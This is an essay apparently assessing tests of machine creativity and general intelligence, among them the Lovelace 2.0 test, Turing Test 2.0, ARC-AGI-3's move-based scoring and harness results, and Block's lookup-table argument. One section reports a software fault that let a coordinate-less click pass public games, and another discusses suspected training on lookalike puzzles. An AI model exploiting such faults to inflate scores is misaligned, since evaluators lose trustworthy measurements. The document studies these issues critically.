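To turn passes into a score, each evaluator sets a series of challenges. The first has one constraint, the second has two, and so on until the system fails. If nᵢ is the number of the challenge at which the system first fails evaluator i, and |H| is the number of evaluators, the score is

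Σ nᵢ / |H|.

If a system first fails at challenge 4 with one evaluator, challenge 6 with a second and challenge 11 with a third, its score is 7, the average of the three. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but strictly that mean is 6, since a system that first fails at challenge 4 has passed three.

Counting constraints is a crude way to measure difficulty. "Include a dog" and "make every sentence a palindrome" each count as one, and Riedl concedes that measuring the difficulty of a given set may need further work. The score also depends heavily on reliability, because the first failure ends the series. A system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each challenge would pass 9 on average before failing, while one with a 95 per cent chance would pass 19.

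Riedl's test is also less decisive than its name suggests. A system passes or fails each challenge, but Riedl sets no score at which it counts as creative or intelligent. The evaluator ignores aesthetic merit, and the artefact need not be better than what an unskilled person could make. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) treats success by that standard as compelling evidence of intelligence. Success is weaker evidence of creativity. In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator would pass, since most of them needed a description of the story's world in advance. Language models now write stories to order, and one that passes a long series of challenges has shown that it can follow a complicated brief, but not necessarily that it is creative.

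His best defence is that the evaluator may keep adding constraints until only a novel and surprising artefact could meet them all. But the test then measures whatever each evaluator takes creativity to be, as *Creativity and Machine Learning* puts it, and it requires a lot of human labour. It also cannot show whether a system invents its own goals, because the evaluator supplies the goal.

### Turing Test 2.0

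Mappouras (2025) returns to a pass-or-fail test in *Turing Test 2.0*. The test is for general intelligence, but he defines this as the ability to generate new usable information, which is close to what Lovelace meant by originating.

Mappouras explains the idea with the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who reads only English sits in a locked room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to write replies that make them think he knows the language. Mappouras calls the instructions functional information because they enable the man to do something. The meaning of the notes is non-functional information because it is in the room but the man cannot use it. Even if a note explained how to escape, he would stay locked in. If he worked out what the characters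 mean from the patterns in how they recur, he would turn non-functional information into functional information and could leave.

Mappouras argues that training is different because a teacher only passes on functional information that already exists. If all systems learned this way, the total could never grow and there would be no scientific discoveries, so some systems must generate functional information themselves.

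For a test, let F be the system's functional information, N its non-functional information, and i the information that it needs for a task T. Mappouras sets three rules:

1. N contains i.
2. F contains no part of i.
3. During the test, the system receives no outside information except whether each attempt passed or failed.

His example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. F was the knowledge of how Enigma encrypts a message, and N was the pile of intercepted messages. The missing i was the observation that certain words recurred in the messages, such as names, dates and weather terms, so codebreakers could look for only those. The pattern had been in the intercepts from the start, but codebreakers couldn't use it until Turing noticed it.

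A system passes if, after any number of attempts, it can solve task T consistently from then on, which rules out lucky guesses. Mappouras holds that passing any one such test establishes general intelligence, but that failing proves little, since the system may succeed later or on another task.

His framework avoids the main weakness of the Lovelace Test because a pass depends on what the system contained beforehand rather than on what its designers can explain. The pass would stand even if researchers traced every step by which *i* became usable.

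### Clocks and stop signs

Mappouras gave GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 two tasks. He first asked how an analogue clock shows the time and where the hands point at half past six. All four answered correctly, so N contained the information. He then asked for a picture of a clock showing half past six. Most of the pictures showed roughly ten past ten, the time clocks usually show in advertisements. Only ChatGPT came close. After context and corrections, it sometimes drew a clock with a single hand pointing at the 6. Mappouras had explained to the models what was wrong with their pictures, which the third rule does not allow, so even a run of correct clocks after his explanations should not have counted.

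The second task was to draw a hexagonal stop sign. Again all four models described both a stop sign and a hexagon correctly, but three kept drawing octagons. ChatGPT sometimes drew a hexagon after being given context and corrections, though it failed again in each new chat. Mappouras concluded that none of the models had passed.

Newer models do better on clocks. In October 2026, *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 20 current models by asking for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. With the times given in digits, all three clocks were right in 34 per cent of the images. This task is harder than drawing a single clock, so the figure is not directly comparable with Mappouras's results. Results also varied widely between models. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time, while three other models set every clock to 10:10 whatever the text asked for.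 Adding a diagram of the dials raised the share of fully correct images to 75 per cent, which means many models could copy the angles of the hands but could not work them out from text.

The two GPT models appear to meet the demand for consistent success, although Cazzaniga made only a few images per model. They may still fail the second rule, which requires that they had not already learned to draw such clocks. Mappouras had to assume this of his four models, reasoning that clock pictures on the web mostly show 10:10 or 2:50. The assumption looks weaker for Sunburst, which set only 8 of 54 clocks to 10:10 when Cazzaniga requested no particular time, whereas Nano Banana Pro set all 54 to 10:10. Sunburst may have seen a different mix of clocks in training, or something else may have made it less likely to default to 10:10.

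An experiment from November 2026 shows how easily developers could close the gap. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues) reports that four image models placed both clock hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1 per cent of pictures. The team then trained one of the models on computer-drawn clocks covering all twelve hours and added a component that feeds it the angles of the hands as numbers. Accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 per cent, depending on who or what read the clocks. This counts as teaching under Mappouras's rules, so the model does not pass, but an outsider who saw only the finished pictures could not tell the result from a pass.

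### What a model already contains

Mappouras expected developers to fill such gaps with better-balanced training data, and he proposed two further tests that do not rely on guesses about the data. In the Single Discipline Test, developers train a model on one field up to a chosen date, such as music up to about 1800. The model passes if it produces a kind of music that people invented later.

This is the best available answer to the problem of hidden training data, because the examiner chooses the data. It is also expensive, and Mappouras admits that it may be hard to know which data would give a model exactly the intended F. The result would apply only to the specially trained model, not to the commercial one that somebody wants to certify. Oddly, his formal definition gives credit only for information that people have since discovered, so a model that invented a genre nobody has ever composed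 in would get no credit.

In the Generational Test, one model produces all the training data for the next, which trains a third, and so on. The series passes if a later model can do something that the first could not. Mappouras points to experiments in which models trained this way got worse until they produced noise, a result known as model collapse. The game-playing program AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample. In 2017 it started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and became far stronger. It used the rules of Go to determine who had won, but the test's third rule allows such pass-or-fail feedback. On a literal reading of the test, AlphaGo Zero passed, so by Mappouras's definition a program that can only play Go has general intelligence. Bringsjord would fail the program because Go has a known algorithm.

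Mappouras could accept this result, since his threshold requires only some new functional information, however narrow the field. He also suggests ranking passing systems by how little information they needed or how quickly they succeeded. But if a system can pass by succeeding in one field, its pass is no reason to expect new work from it in another.

The consistency requirement is also difficult for chat models to meet. Mappouras requires i to become a lasting part of F, but a model with fixed parameters cannot add anything to F, and without a stored memory it starts every new chat from the same state. If it draws the right clock every time, it either already had the skill or works out the answer afresh in each chat, and neither meets the requirement. The simplest fix is to treat the harness as part of the system, so that a note saved in its memory counts as newly acquired information. The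 model and its memory would then pass the test together, and deleting the notes could undo the pass.

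## The case for measuring how fast a system adapts to unseen tasks

Mappouras had to guess what his four models had already learned about clocks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) had suggested a different approach, in which a system is given tasks nobody could have prepared it for and is measured on how efficiently it learns to do them.

François Chollet, who worked at Google when he wrote the paper, uses chess to explain why. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, so they are probably quick to learn other things too. The same inference fails for a machine, because its builders may have programmed it with good strategies or trained it on millions of games. With unlimited built-in knowledge ("priors") or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, so a high score may reflect the developers more than the system. Chollet concludes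 that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people learn a new card game and end up playing equally well, one after ten minutes and the other after a month of practice, the first learned far more from each hand. His formal definition accounts for the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, and the system's priors and experience.

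Tests of adaptation appeal to anyone who wants to certify creativity because they try to use only tasks the system has never met. Someone working on an open problem cannot have practised the solution either. But whether systems that learn new games quickly also produce good new work has to be tested separately.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of tests called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

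The ARC Prize Foundation kept its official puzzles secret, but its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes signs that secrecy was not enough. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code, yet in its reasoning the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model trained this way has little left to work out.

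The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols (green does not mean "go"). A player needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

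The foundation wants the games to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to learn something. Modelling means building a picture of the game that predicts what each action will do. Goal-setting means identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions. Planning and execution means finding a route to such a state and changing course when something unexpected happens.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation had ten members of the public try each one at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed all its levels on first sight. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, even if as many as eight failed. Six or more people solved many of the games.

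The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which carries a small risk of leaks because the models run on outside servers. It reserves the other 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

The designers also had to check that the games differ from one another. In practice, they take a program that solves game A and another that solves game B, and ask whether a single program at most half their combined length could solve both. If so, the games are probably too similar.

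This catches only near-duplicates. If two 500-line solvers have 400 lines in common, a combined program needs 600 lines, made up of the 400 shared lines and 100 specific to each game. That is only 40 per cent shorter than the original total of 1,000, so the games pass as different. In general, a pair fails only if a program that solves both games is no longer than the longer of the two original solvers. Even when a pair passes, there may be a shorter combined program that the designers have not found.

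### Scoring by the number of moves

A model's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with a person. If the person needs h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

If the person takes 10 moves and the AI takes 100, h/a is 0.1 and the score is its square, 1 per cent. An AI that takes 20 moves gets 25 per cent. Squaring penalises trial and error, and the cap keeps one unusual shortcut from dominating the average. The formula printed in the paper also squares the cap, which would allow 132 per cent, but the accompanying text sets the maximum at 115 per cent. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by number of moves and uses the middle person's count, or the third person's if there were four.

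Under the official procedure, the AI in the first example would actually score zero. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the AI has used five times the median person's moves on a level, or about 50 moves here.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67 per cent. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people scores only 25 per cent. A percentage on its own therefore doesn't show how many games a model can finish.

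Only moves count, so a model can reason for hours between moves without lowering its score. The formula also does not account for what the model learned before the game began, although prior learning was central to Chollet's argument in 2019. The foundation deals with prior learning by trying to keep the games unfamiliar, and the meaning of a high score depends on how well that works.

The rules have changed since the launch. In March, h came from the second-best of ten players and no level could score above 100 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in that report with 0.37 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in the April version of the foundation's paper with 0.50 per cent. The difference hardly mattered while every model was below 1 per cent, but it would matter for a certificate with a pass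 mark.

### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

At launch, the official leaderboard gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, which was meant to be fair but handicapped some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in a setup that discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI then reran the model with two of its own settings, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. Chollet responded that software built for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

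ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

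Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newest figures, which ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
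| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Most of what Astra lacked in the standard setup was apparently memory. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the gap between the two columns, but that seems too strong. The adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, lets the model keep its own train of thought and supplies no strategy for the games. A person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would also play badly. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. Its score with the standard harness rose from 38.6 per cent at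 medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, while its score with the adapter stayed between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent from medium effort upwards.

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and plan with it. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8, then reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the better result. The 99 per cent score therefore depended on two models and a human-designed method, and the games were already public.

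### What the goal-setting component measures

"Goal-setting" here means goal inference, so it isn't evidence about whether a system can set goals that nobody gave it. The foundation's prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what counts as winning, but a designer decided that before the model made its first move.

A system that ignored the win condition to pursue a goal it had invented would score zero, however well it achieved that goal. It might, for example, arrange the coloured blocks into an elaborate symmetrical pattern. Its score would not distinguish it from a system that failed to understand the game.

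The label does have a reasonable defence. A player may have to change the shape of a key before getting through a door, and nobody lists that step. The player has to form the intermediate goal, which might count as invented even though it serves the goal of winning. But the designer usually built the level around that step. The exceptions are shortcuts the designer did not foresee, and the scoring gives little credit for those. In the foundation's own example, an AI finds a way to finish a level in 2 moves when people need 20. It would get the same score as an AI that took 17.

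The foundation has also used other names for this component. The conclusion of its paper lists "goal inference", ARC Prize described it in September as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards", and Faisal reports the term "goal acquisition" from the December results. All three describe the games better than the original definition, which referred to the agent's "own intrinsic drive".

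Even goal inference has no score of its own, because the formula counts only moves. The models' written reasoning is more informative. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by step 23 how to rotate and place the pieces, but then worked towards the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that did not exist. In another, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7's error is a fairly clear failure to infer the goal after learning the controls, and the score alone would not have revealed it.

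### Shortcuts, perception and lookalike training

*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that simple strategies are enough for all 25 public games. Ten need only a single blind action, and eight more need one action repeated up to 200 times. A fault involving a click without coordinates also gets past 18 games in one step.

Some of these wins are probably software errors. A player has to complete each game's several levels in order, so one legitimate action could hardly finish a game. In the game Liew examined most closely, the program logged an error just before it reported a win, though Liew says the mechanism remains unconfirmed. Random play solved none of the five games he tried it on. The foundation also required, in its own tests, that random play not beat any level after the tutorial within a million steps.

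The foundation never counts the public games towards official scores. It even released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. Liew agrees that only the private games can serve as a genuine test, so his objection is mainly a reason to distrust anyone who advertises a public score.

Perception is a problem because people see a coloured picture, while a model may receive the same picture as 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several formats. With the raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves and failed. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could write code, it finished in 6, compared with about 10 for a person. Banwait concludes that the main obstacle is seeing the game, and that planning matters much less.

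This was a single trial on one level. In a second experiment, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and succeeded in 6 moves with a briefing. But the briefing also explained what the objects do, which is part of what a player is supposed to discover, so it gave the model far more than a clearer view of the screen.

The foundation had answered the perception objection in its paper. Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it was given a harness from Duke University, so it could evidently read the format. On another game it scored 0 with and without the harness. This reply is only partly convincing, because the harness let the model analyse the grids with Python code, which may have enabled it to see them properly. Astra's results make it unlikely that the format still holds back the best models. But the format may well have contributed to the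 scores below 1 per cent in March, and if so, those scores understated how well the models could reason.

The objection about training is the hardest to answer, because it applies Chollet's own argument to his test. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it scored nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

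One would expect that pattern if a developer had produced part of the system's skill by training it on similar games, but ordinary variation between two small sets of games could also explain it. The foundation responds that the private games use different mechanics from the public ones, and that it aims to rank only systems that nobody has specially prepared. It can enforce the first condition but not the second, since it cannot inspect a company's training data.

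The 2026 competition weakens the defence further. In the spring, the foundation argued that hand-built strategies do not carry over to unseen games. Faisal reports that by December a team called Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, although Banwait notes that entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. The winner of an earlier stage had scored 1.21 per cent. The competition uses private games, so software built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 evidently can work on games its builders have never seen. By Chollet's reasoning, some of the credit for such a score belongs to the builders, but the score does not show how much.

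### Whether any benchmark measures generality

The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn anything people can learn with no more effort than they need. ARC-AGI-3 tests one family of skills, in small worlds where nothing happens until the player moves. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a warning of AGI's arrival. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on it, made a more careful claim in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that solving the benchmark would not mean that AGI exists, but that people could be very confident AGI did not exist while the benchmark remained unsolved.

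Donkers made this distinction while the benchmark was still unsolved, so it was not invented to explain away Astra's success. ARC Prize also called the test a limited evaluation in September and said that saturating it does not prove AGI, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. However, a series of tests that works this way can only show that a system lacks something, because each success leads to a harder test.

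The claim that a low score shows a lack of general intelligence is also less secure than it looks, because it assumes that a generally intelligent system would do well in the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 or 38.3 per cent depending on whether it could keep its reasoning, so a low score can reflect the conditions of the test.

A comment in the journal Nature in 2026 rejected the search for a threshold altogether. It argued that general intelligence in machines is already here and that there is no bright-line test for it. If that is right, the models of March 2026 could have had general intelligence while scoring below 1 per cent, and Astra's 99.9 per cent was not the moment it arrived. Chollet could answer that this leaves the word with too little content, since every person who solved the games in San Francisco could do something that those models could not. Both sides can accept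 the same scores, because they disagree about whether general intelligence requires learning new things as efficiently as people do or is compatible with large gaps. No further benchmark result would settle that. (Some sceptics hold that machines cannot have general intelligence at all, whatever they score.)

A certificate of creativity would not need the word "general" if scores on unfamiliar games predicted good new work. The little evidence available suggests that they predict it weakly at best. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. That same month, OpenAI published its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, one of the most admired mathematical results produced by AI. A different model may have produced the counterexample, and the standard test setup probably understated what GPT-5.5 could do. Even so, an examiner who required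 a good ARC-AGI-3 score that month would have rejected every leading model listed.

ARC Prize now treats invention as a separate target. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to address what it calls the "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 could score every game automatically because they had fixed the win conditions in advance. For ARC-AGI-4, they will need a way to score good answers that they have not thought of.

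## The case for judging the process instead of the output

ARC-AGI-4 will presumably score what a system does, however it measures invention. Defenders of the process view think this cannot settle whether the system is creative, because the same output can be produced in different ways, only some of which are creative. If a teacher learns that a student's fine sonnet was written by the student's sister, she changes her opinion of the student but not of the sonnet.

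The modest form of the view is that outputs can mislead. The stronger form is that no test of outputs could be enough, however long or well designed, and it rests largely on a 1981 argument about conversation.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. It works as follows:

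1. People can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly.
2. A large team of programmers with a very large grant lists all of those conversations. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
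4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block describes a machine that has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, because its programmers listed the replies in advance. He says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. To prepare it for a longer test, the programmers would only need to extend the list.

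Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. He plays black against the first and white against the second, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both grandmasters face brilliant play, but they are playing each other.

Block accepts that a machine can have intelligence of its own. If engineers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. He also imagines Martians who share our films and journals but whose psychology is quite different from ours, and he would count them as intelligent. He holds only that certain processes, such as looking up somebody else's reply, disqualify a system.

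The argument also applies to creativity. Suppose the list contains a good poem for every possible request. Every poem the machine prints was already on its tape, so anything new in the poems is the programmers' work.

Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, a good enough examiner could detect this without looking inside the machine. Block had already considered questions about this morning's news, which a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years couldn't answer either, though nobody would call the castaway unintelligent.

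### What the machine's impossible size leaves open

Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each possible remark. Since the judge types only half the sentences, it would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still far more than the number of atoms.

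Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *means*. That seems right as a reply to a definition, but an examiner has to work out what kind of process produced an existing system's answers. The machine's size is very informative for that. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if it could store a whole conversation in one bit, it would hold a negligible fraction of the list. A real system that copes with an hour of unpredictable questions must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete conversations.

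One could define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources required. Block points out that this definition concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on the internal process. He also doubts that it would work. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body could predict your replies for a year as easily as for an hour, and he thinks it would not be intelligent either. This second example is much less convincing than the first. The simulation would contain a working copy of everything that goes on in your brain, and plenty of people would say it thinks.

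Block's more realistic suggestion is to combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Such a hybrid might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored and ramble.

A language model may also be a mixture, though of a different kind, since it can reproduce some of its training text and also handle requests that nobody has made before. An examiner needs to know how much of a particular answer was stored. The risk that it was stored is high for a famous test item, such as listing uses for a brick, because thousands of answers are online, and low for a problem that nobody had solved. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture was not stored in advance, unless somebody had already found it and not disclosed it.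 Block's argument is therefore weakest against the results that people most want to call creative, though parts of such a result may still come from published work.

### The requirement of agency

Some processes other than copying also seem to rule out creativity. A diamond formed deep in the earth may be beautiful and unlike any other, but hardly anyone would call the earth creative for making it. Berys Gaut says the same of a tree that grows an elegant canopy, since a tree has no beliefs or desires and so does not act. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that we would think anyone who called a sunset creative was talking nonsense.

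Pearson and colleagues call the principle behind these examples the Intentional Agency Condition, which requires creative work to come from purposeful action. Its defenders usually take this to mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. According to Paul and Stokes, the condition holds because calling people creative praises them, and it makes no sense to praise people for something they weren't responsible for.

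If the condition holds and current AI has no conscious goals, its results are at most what Mark Runco calls "pseudo-creativity". An examiner would then have to find out whether a system is conscious before its work could count as creative. Some philosophers avoid this by loosening the condition. Following Daniel Dennett, they attribute intentions to anything whose behaviour we can best predict that way, whether or not it is conscious. They get some support from human artists, many of whom begin without a clear idea of what they are making and cannot say afterwards how they did it.

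Others keep the condition but say that people supplied the intentions through the program, the training data and the prompt. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could foresee what the system would produce. The Lovelace Test, which requires that designers be unable to explain the output, showed that ignorance alone is a poor guide to who deserves credit. The reply still has some force here, because a foundation that pays a chemist to look for a new catalyst also intends a discovery it can't foresee, and we credit the chemist.

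### Inferring an ability from what a system does

Pearson and colleagues want to explain the examples without the condition. They start from Peter Langland-Hassan's comparison of creativity to tuning. Strumming a guitar tuned to an open chord produces a harmony, and this is no accident, even if the player had no particular sound in mind. In a similar way, training tunes a neural network and experience tunes a songwriter.

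Pearson and colleagues think that tuning is not enough, because a well-tuned system might keep producing the same thing. On their account, when we call something creative, we infer that it has an organisation that could go on producing new and valuable work. The spilled paint is not creative because it gives us no reason to expect another good picture from the next spill. Intentions matter only as evidence of such an organisation. If a sealed box kept producing masterpieces, they would call it creative even if it could not explain how it worked.

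Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, which looks like a problem for an account of creativity based on repetition. Its proponents reply that *Wuthering Heights* took many smaller creative feats, and that Brontë planned it and dealt with obstacles as she wrote. This seems right, and it is useful for testing AI because a long project with a full record can provide many observations of the same system, rather than the one provided by an unexplained success.

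The sealed box is harder to accept because it might contain a thousand unpublished poems by a recluse and print one a day. It would then produce good new work for almost three years with no ability of its own. Repetition is good evidence against luck, but to rule out copying, an examiner has to set tasks that nobody could have prepared for or look inside the box. Pearson and colleagues' definition excludes the recluse's poems because it requires the organisation to be the main cause of the work, but their most reliable kind of evidence does not exclude them.

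They also appeal to the way people talk. The phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in English-language books since about 2017 and, recently, more common in news stories. They admit that some of the writers using it may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for making pictures and music, so the counts are weak evidence about what people believe and even weaker evidence about the systems.

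For certification, though, an account based on ability has an advantage over one based on conscious intention. Ability directly affects whether a system will keep producing good work, while intention matters only if it makes further success more likely.

### Doing something creative and being creative

Franceschelli and Musolesi try to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two senses of "creativity". *Functionalist* creativity depends on observable features of the result, namely whether it is new, valuable and surprising. *Ontological* creativity also depends on how the work came about, on the maker's character and purposes, and on the maker's exchange with the people around them.

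Franceschelli and Musolesi credit AI agents with functionalist creativity, and they look for it in the separate steps as well as in the final product. A step can be creative without affecting the product, as when a chef invents a new way of cutting carrots that makes no difference to the stew. In Boden's terms, they find combinational and exploratory creativity in current agents, but not transformational creativity. One of their examples is a new formula in theoretical physics, which GPT-5.2 found by simplifying a series of expressions and spotting the general pattern. They class this as extending a pattern, whereas transformational work would change the terms in which the problem is posed.

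Franceschelli and Musolesi expect a limit because a language model samples from a probability distribution learned from human text. This is a weak reason, because such a distribution covers sentences that nobody has ever written, and Kekulé could have stated his proposal about benzene in words that chemists already used. Franceschelli and Musolesi also allow that further training might push a model away from human habits. They suggest that an agent might show transformational creativity by inventing a new programming paradigm or an unprecedented artistic style. Those are outputs, so even here the decisive evidence would be what the system produced.

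On the ontological side, they think agents have made some progress over bare language models. An agent can evaluate a draft and try again, which resembles the psychologist Teresa Amabile's account of the creative process, and it can respond to its surroundings and to other agents. But they think agents still lack motivation of their own, continual learning and intention. What happens in one episode usually leaves the underlying model unchanged, and a chatbot can decline a request but cannot choose to generate nothing. They trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness and conclude that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative, on the stricter definitions, also takes sentience.

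Some of these requirements are much easier to check than others. A developer knows whether a model's parameters change after release, and an auditor could confirm it. But there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so an auditor would have to certify ontological creativity without verifying its most important condition.

### Deutsch's demand for a theory

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, asks whether a system can create explanations, not whether it is conscious. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all knowledge grows by guessing and then criticising the guesses. Even imitation requires this. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for before they can copy the method intelligently. Adjusting the probabilities of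 existing guesses cannot produce a new one.

Deutsch contrasts this with chess programs, which he says have improved since Turing's first design of 1948 only by confining the search more tightly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. A thinking program could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a different game. Deutsch sees goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker makes up and revises along the way, so inventing goals is central to creativity.

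A creative program is difficult to test because there is no fixed list of correct outputs for it. Deutsch illustrates the problem by imagining Disobedience as a compulsory school subject with an exam at the end of term, where pupils would presumably get extra credit for not turning up.

Deutsch made a more general case against behavioural tests in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The blog post *AGI and the beginning of infinity* summarises his argument that an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in an answer was in the program's input and how much the program created. Block's machine is the extreme case, in which the program created none of the knowledge.

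Deutsch wants a theory instead. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he was asked what would be a sign of AGI, by which he means a program that can think in this sense. He replied that the sign would be a book or paper, not something in the machine. It would explain what distinguishes such programs and why any program with that property would be an AGI. One could use that explanation to check whether a given program has the property.

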